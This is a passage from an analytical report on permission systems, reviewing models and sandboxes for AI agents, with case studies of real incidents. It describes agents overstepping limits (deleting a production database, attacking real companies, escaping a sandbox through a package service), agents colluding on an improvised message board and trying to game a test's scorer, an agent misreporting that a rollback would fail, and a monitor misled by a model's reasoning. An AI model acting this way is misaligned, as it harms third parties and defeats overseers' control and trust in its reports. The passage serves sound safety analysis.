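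People who tire of prompts also switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which Anthropic considers much the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues similarly found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". Auto mode suspends rules this broad while it runs.

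A well-chosen boundary can reduce permission prompts without removing protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in internal use. OpenAI advises teams whose reviewer receives too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent often needs.

People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a developer can reject a plan because it is poor, but they suggest that people read the plans.

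### What a reviewing model misses

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the actions the first flagged, and can allow them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an overeager agent tried to do something dangerous.

| Reviewer | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
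|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage increased the miss rate, which is the opposite of what an extra layer should do, because an action goes ahead if either stage allows it. If *m* is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, the combined miss rate is

0.066 + (1 − 0.066) × *m* = 0.17,

so *m* is about 11%. Anyone counting safeguards should therefore check how the software combines their answers, because a second opinion that can overrule a refusal makes a defence weaker.

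Anthropic had a good reason to accept this. If a task takes 50 actions and each has an independent 8.5% chance of a false alarm, almost 99% of tasks will have at least one. If the chance is 0.4%, only about 18% will. A false alarm doesn't usually end the task, because the agent receives a reason for the refusal and can try something safer.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic says it is better for people who had switched off all the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. Its later experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

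OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeagerness. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been users' mistakes rather than false alarms, since users approve almost everything. We can't use these figures to compare the companies' reviewers, because they were tested on different cases.

The two companies disagree about what information a reviewer should get. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file can lead it to approve an action. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job number 123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer gets some of the agent's messages and tool results, and can look up missing facts. Anthropic tried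 including this material and found that its reviewer did worse on overeager actions, which is some evidence for its choice, though another model might use the extra information better.

Both companies plan for an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. They tell it to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to reach the same result through a workaround. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If the reviewer gives no answer, both programs refuse the action, so these layers follow the permission rule of refusing by default.

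Neither reviewer is meant to catch everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

### A survey of permission systems

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They found 30 systems by following citations from well-known papers, then excluded 9, including those that apply one policy to every user. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

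Users need their own permissions because they want different things. A company could let its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel agency, and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number.

Michael and Roesner compared the proposals on three aims.

| Aim | Systems that pursue it, out of 21 |
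|---|---|
| Little work for the user | 12 |
| Policies with a precise formal meaning | 11 |
| Enforcement that gives the same answer every time | 12 |

None of the 21 fully achieved all three. Five required little work and had predictable enforcement, and two required little work and had formal policies. Nobody had proved that the software enforcing the policy was correct. Michael and Roesner think such proofs would be worth the effort because this software is a small part of any agent. Littlewood and Rushby's simple second system is based on the same reasoning.

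Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were better at this, but tended to offer either frequent prompts or a reviewing model that users could barely control. In the Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead without any prompt. In one test it created a draft email, and its later explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work. Codex showed more clearly when its reviewing model was on, and let users turn it off.

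These findings are limited to what two researchers could see from outside, and the products change every few weeks. The missing prompt still matters, because a user who sees "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked, and so may grant broader access.

### Permissions for one task at a time

Even an agent that can do almost anything needs only a narrow set of permissions for any one task, so a system could work out that set when the task starts and drop it when the task ends. Five of the surveyed systems predict a policy from the user's request or other context, without asking the user to write one.

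MiniScope, one of the systems in the survey, uses an integer linear program to find the smallest set of privileges that a job needs. This is a standard method for choosing the cheapest combination of yes-or-no options that meets some requirements. A simplified version of the calculation would go like this:

1. List the actions the task needs.
2. List the available permissions and the actions each one allows.
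3. Give each permission *i* a weight *wᵢ* for how much harm it could do, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the system grants it and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Choose the values of *xᵢ* that make the sum of *wᵢxᵢ* as small as possible while covering every action on the first list.

Suppose an agent has to find a restaurant booking and cancel it. "Read bookings" has a weight of 1, "change bookings" has a weight of 3, and "manage the whole account", which covers both actions, has a weight of 10. The solver grants the first two permissions, since their total weight of 4 is less than 10. A person in a hurry might well have granted the third, like the developers who gave their cloud applications wildcard permissions.

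The solver finds the best answer to the problem it receives, but somebody has to supply the list of actions and the weights. If the list leaves out "check the cancellation fee", the agent will get stuck or have to ask. If the list wrongly includes "delete account", the solver will grant that too.

Other systems let people write rules that the software checks while the agent works. Progent's rules follow a fixed structure, and the user chooses one of three responses for when the agent breaks a rule. AgentSpec lets users write their own program as a policy. This makes it the most flexible of the 21 systems, but the user's program may contain mistakes.

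#### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design aimed mainly at attackers who plant instructions in data, gives different models different jobs and different privileges. A system built on that idea might handle the database request in three steps:

1. A planning model reads only the developer's request and writes a fixed plan: look up the test database's address, clear that database, run the tests.
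2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the configuration file and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan, and checks each value against a policy before using it.

In this design, text hidden in the configuration file could change the address, but it couldn't add a step, such as emailing the customer records to somebody. This is valuable against attackers but does less against the accident, because the wrong label also produces a wrong address, and the plan then clears the wrong database. Only the policy check in the third step can prevent that, and only if somebody has written down which addresses the agent may clear.

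A fixed plan is also hard to adapt when something unexpected happens. If the test database turns out to be locked, an ordinary agent can investigate, but the planning model has already finished. Michael and Roesner report that such designs are hard to keep flexible. Their survey classifies systems by design but doesn't compare how many tasks each one completes, so it can't show how much useful work a team would give up for the extra protection.

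### Who writes the policy?

The company that makes an agent can write a permission policy for everyone, an administrator can write one for an organisation, users can write their own, or a model can write one for each task. The company doesn't know what a particular user needs. Administrators know more, and both Claude Code and Codex let them set rules that users can't override. Users know most about their own work but often write rules that are far too broad, as the figures on Python show.

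A model can write a narrow policy in seconds, as often as needed. But if it takes the database's address from the mislabelled file, the enforcement point will allow the accident, just as it would if an administrator had copied the wrong address.

The policy and the action could therefore fail for the same reason, especially if one model writes both. A team can reduce this risk by having the policy written before the agent reads any files, using only the developer's request and facts that an administrator has checked. Having a different model write the policy would help somewhat, though language models often misjudge the same cases.

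The agent must not be able to widen its own policy during the task or approve its own exceptions. Anthropic's reviewer treats changes to the agent's own permission settings as actions to block. Michael and Roesner distinguish a model that writes a policy from one that writes the program enforcing it. They don't consider enforcement predictable in the second case, because the model may write a faulty program or be influenced by hidden instructions.

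Another advantage of a policy written for one task is that a person can read it before the agent acts. If people reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, they might pay more attention to one page listing what the agent may access than to 50 separate prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this with dangerous policies the way Anthropic tested dangerous commands, and people might come to approve policies automatically too.

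### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

The best argument for judgement is that whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user wanted. Uploading code to the team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public site may be a serious leak. An instruction to "clean up old branches" might mean the copies on the developer's laptop or the shared ones colleagues use. A fixed rule can check where the code is going, but it can't work out which branches the user meant.

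Rules also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer is somewhat less predictable than rules, though it handles a wider range of situations, and they hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. If strict rules lead people to use bypass mode, a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions may protect them better than a sandbox they have switched off.

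Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue for enforcement outside the model. They treat a coding agent as an operating system, since it manages files, programs and network connections, and check whether it has equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They find full equivalents for 11 and none for 65, most of which are protections.

They judge defences by three long-standing criteria for an enforcement point: programs can't bypass it, programs can't alter it, and people can verify that it works. Rules written in a model's instructions meet none of these. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, they found that access checks often applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process, so a check on one tool did not cover every way to reach the same file.

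By these criteria, a reviewing model is much better than an instruction because the acting model can't skip it. But nobody can verify that the reviewing model will judge the next command correctly. A deny rule is easier to verify, but its protection depends on the set-up. On a personal account without company-managed settings, an add-on the user has installed can approve an action that a deny rule forbids. The database server meets the criteria best if the agent has no other way to reach the data.

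Anthropic and OpenAI recommend combining permissions with sandboxing. Anthropic's documentation describes permission rules and sandboxing as complementary, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises people to use the reviewing model in isolated environments. OpenAI describes its reviewer as an addition to good sandbox design, not a replacement for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's similar argument that an agent's safety depends on firm limits on its files, network and working environment as well as on prompts and the model's own behaviour.

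A fixed permission can settle whether the agent may ever access production systems, because the answer doesn't depend on how somebody phrased a request. Within that limit, a reviewing model is more useful for questions such as which test tables the developer wanted to clear.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its finding that testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands raises doubts about this advice, though an engineer who sees one such request a week is much better able to judge it than a tester who has already answered 50. If the agent's account has no rights in production, each change there will need a logged exception, and the engineer should receive few enough requests to read them properly.

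## What do real accidents with AI agents show?

At least two AI agents have wiped a live database, much as the agent does in the database example. One was the agent at PocketOS, whose token gave it access to far more than web domains. The other was Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for users. In July 2025 it deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur.

Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Both rules seem to have been only instructions to the model. The agent was working in development, where programmers build and test changes, but it could still delete production data.

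The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY quotes his post saying that the rollback had worked after all. The recovery layer worked, but he could easily have given up on it because the agent that had caused the damage was also advising him on whether it could be repaired.

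The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which news reports repeated. A language model can produce a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is true, so the statement doesn't explain much.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Tom's Hardware reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, in his words "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases replaced an instruction to the agent with a limit on its permissions, and the better rollback system strengthened a layer of defence.

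### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

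In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

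These were accidents because neither Anthropic nor Irregular wanted to harm those companies, even though the models were carrying out attacks as part of an exercise. Nobody had forbidden the attacks. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look, and "you have no internet access" only described the environment. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. This is a better safeguard because it still applies if the environment is misconfigured. The old sentence became false, which gave a model that had found a connection some reason to think the internet was part of the simulation.

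Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Sealing an environment is a strong way to restrict permissions, but neither company had checked that this one was sealed. The train at Greenford had a similar problem when its protective equipment switched itself off without alerting the driver.

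Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. This exception was reasonable, but safe only while the environment was sealed. The testing software could have enforced that condition by not starting a model without safeguards until a check confirmed that the model could not reach the internet, just as a database server could block large deletions while backups are off.

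In August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case only briefly. The case suggests that an agent, like a car, needs a fallback action that is always available. For most agents, this could be to stop and report that they can't finish.

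### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. That August, OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, each released a report on what happened. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

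The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required each one to attack a program through one specified flaw. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

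The sandbox permitted very few connections, but one was to a service with wider access than the agents had. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare was dangerous for much the same reason. Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions therefore needs to check what each permitted service can do, as well as which services the agent can use.

OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other method would fail. METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope but joined in anyway. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

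Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. The test's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a false solution. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented that check.

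#### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's monitoring detected parts of the problem several times before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Its report describes no immediate response |
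| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | It took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | It began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

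The decision on 27 June was in effect an exception, because staff let a run continue after learning that the agents were using the package service in unintended ways. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, much as senior officials did not know about NASA's launch waivers before the Challenger accident. A formal exception would have required a stated reason, an expiry and a later review. We can't tell whether this would have changed the decision, but it would have given more people a chance to question it.

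OpenAI's repairs after 5 July relied partly on a blocklist. It removed the credentials that agents had shared and blocked the routes it knew they had used, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. After discovering the attack, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing connections from these test environments and later removed the package service from them. Neither step depended on finding every flaw in the service.

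### The cases side by side

The table puts the same questions to five of the cases.

| Case | What was the agent's task? | What else could it do? | Which safeguards existed? | Status of the harmful action | Recorded exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Help build software, with changes frozen | Delete production data | Instructions and a rollback | Forbidden only in words | None reported |
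| Claude Opus 4.7 | Retrieve a secret from a fictional company | Reach real companies online | An environment that should have been sealed, and limited monitoring | Never considered | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a secret in another fictional scenario | Publish software to the world | The same | Never considered | None reported |
| Anthropic's research model | Retrieve a secret in a third scenario | Reach unrelated companies online | The same | Never considered | None reported |
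| OpenAI's agents | Attack a test program through one specified flaw | Use a service with wider access than their own | Instructions, network limits, monitoring and on-call staff | Forbidden in words and partly blocked | None reported, though staff let a run continue after an alert |

In every case, the agent could do much more than its task required. At Replit and in Anthropic's tests, nothing outside the model blocked the harmful action. An ordinary permission check, such as separate database credentials or a disconnected network, would probably have prevented those accidents. Anthropic believes its accidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

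The OpenAI case is more worrying for permission-based designs, because there was an enforcement point and the agents broke through it. Agents that kept trying to finish impossible tasks searched OpenAI's sandbox for weaknesses as an attacker would, even though no person was attacking the company.

Permissions also help less when the task needs broad access. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a rule that only controlled whether it could connect would have allowed all of these actions.

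### Would other layers have stopped them?

Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main cases. The classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5, which recognise and block prohibited hacking, would have stopped all three. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. A new monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it after the accidents, so it may do less well on accidents of a different kind.

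Another set of monitors reads a model's reasoning after a run. These caught the other cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The agent and the monitor failed because of the same bad argument. This supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode reviewer, though that reviewer would also have missed one of the three cases.

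OpenAI makes similar claims about its own safeguards. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model it offers in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. But an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue.

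OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. That is a large benefit from a layer that a model could in principle ignore. It may still be too little when a company runs a test thousands of times. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of an escape and better instructions cut this to 0.01%. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

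1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If agents can share what they find, as they did here, one escape can help all the others.

Models also differ in how they respond to warnings. Anthropic reran parts of the original transcripts after changing the evidence the model saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

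In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real situations. Even so, 30% is far too high to rely on a model's own judgement as the only defence.

### What the developers changed

After these accidents, both companies tightened permissions and added layers of defence. Anthropic's tests of hacking ability now run without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each test begins. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope. A new monitor blocks any escape attempt it detects, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused its outside partners' hacking tests while it introduced these measures, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with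 reduced safeguards to follow the same practices.

OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. It is also putting two separate network barriers around risky work and preventing that work from changing the limits placed on it. In its report, OpenAI recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for each security objective and says least privilege is as vital as ever.

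The most useful change may be to how people respond to alerts. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds. This approach applies refusal by default to the whole run, so that it stops if staff are slow to respond or unsure.

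Both companies also want to remove some of the causes of the agents' behaviour. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. Training can create the same tendency. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing its surroundings, and did so more often as one training run went on.

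Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks, many of which earlier models had passed by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before that training. This is fairly good evidence that flawed training tasks can be a latent condition, though Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause.

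Anthropic was already trying to remove such tasks before the July disclosures. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers, who were another layer of defence, had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

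### How far can we generalise from these cases?

These cases are a poor sample of agents' accidents. The public knows about the Replit deletion because Lemkin posted about it. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own accident, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. According to a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, nothing in Anthropic's response suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter puts the gap between the first incident and its discovery at about three months, but including the January case makes it about seven.

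Four of the five cases in the table were also tests in which the developer had asked a model to hack something and switched off the model's usual safeguards. We can learn quite a lot from them about what can happen when containment fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often an agent doing ordinary office work will cause an accident.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies responsible, and one of them, Anthropic, has already revised parts of its account. In July, it described its accidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they said they believed. Anthropic also reran the transcript of the research model that had stopped on its own, starting from various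 points. The model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

METR's investigation is more independent, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact it. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes, so the claims about which safeguards would have worked are still OpenAI's own. The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

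METR has called for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would address it. The Decoder reports that the investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Nobody has counted the accidents that either design prevented. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but that rate covers only one company's hacking tests, most of which may have been properly sealed. Mistaken deletions rarely become news when a database server refuses them or a human approver catches them. To compare the designs, researchers would need records of the dangerous actions that each safeguard stopped as well as those it let through. Enforcement points often log their refusals already, so companies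 could start by publishing how many of the refused actions would have done serious harm.
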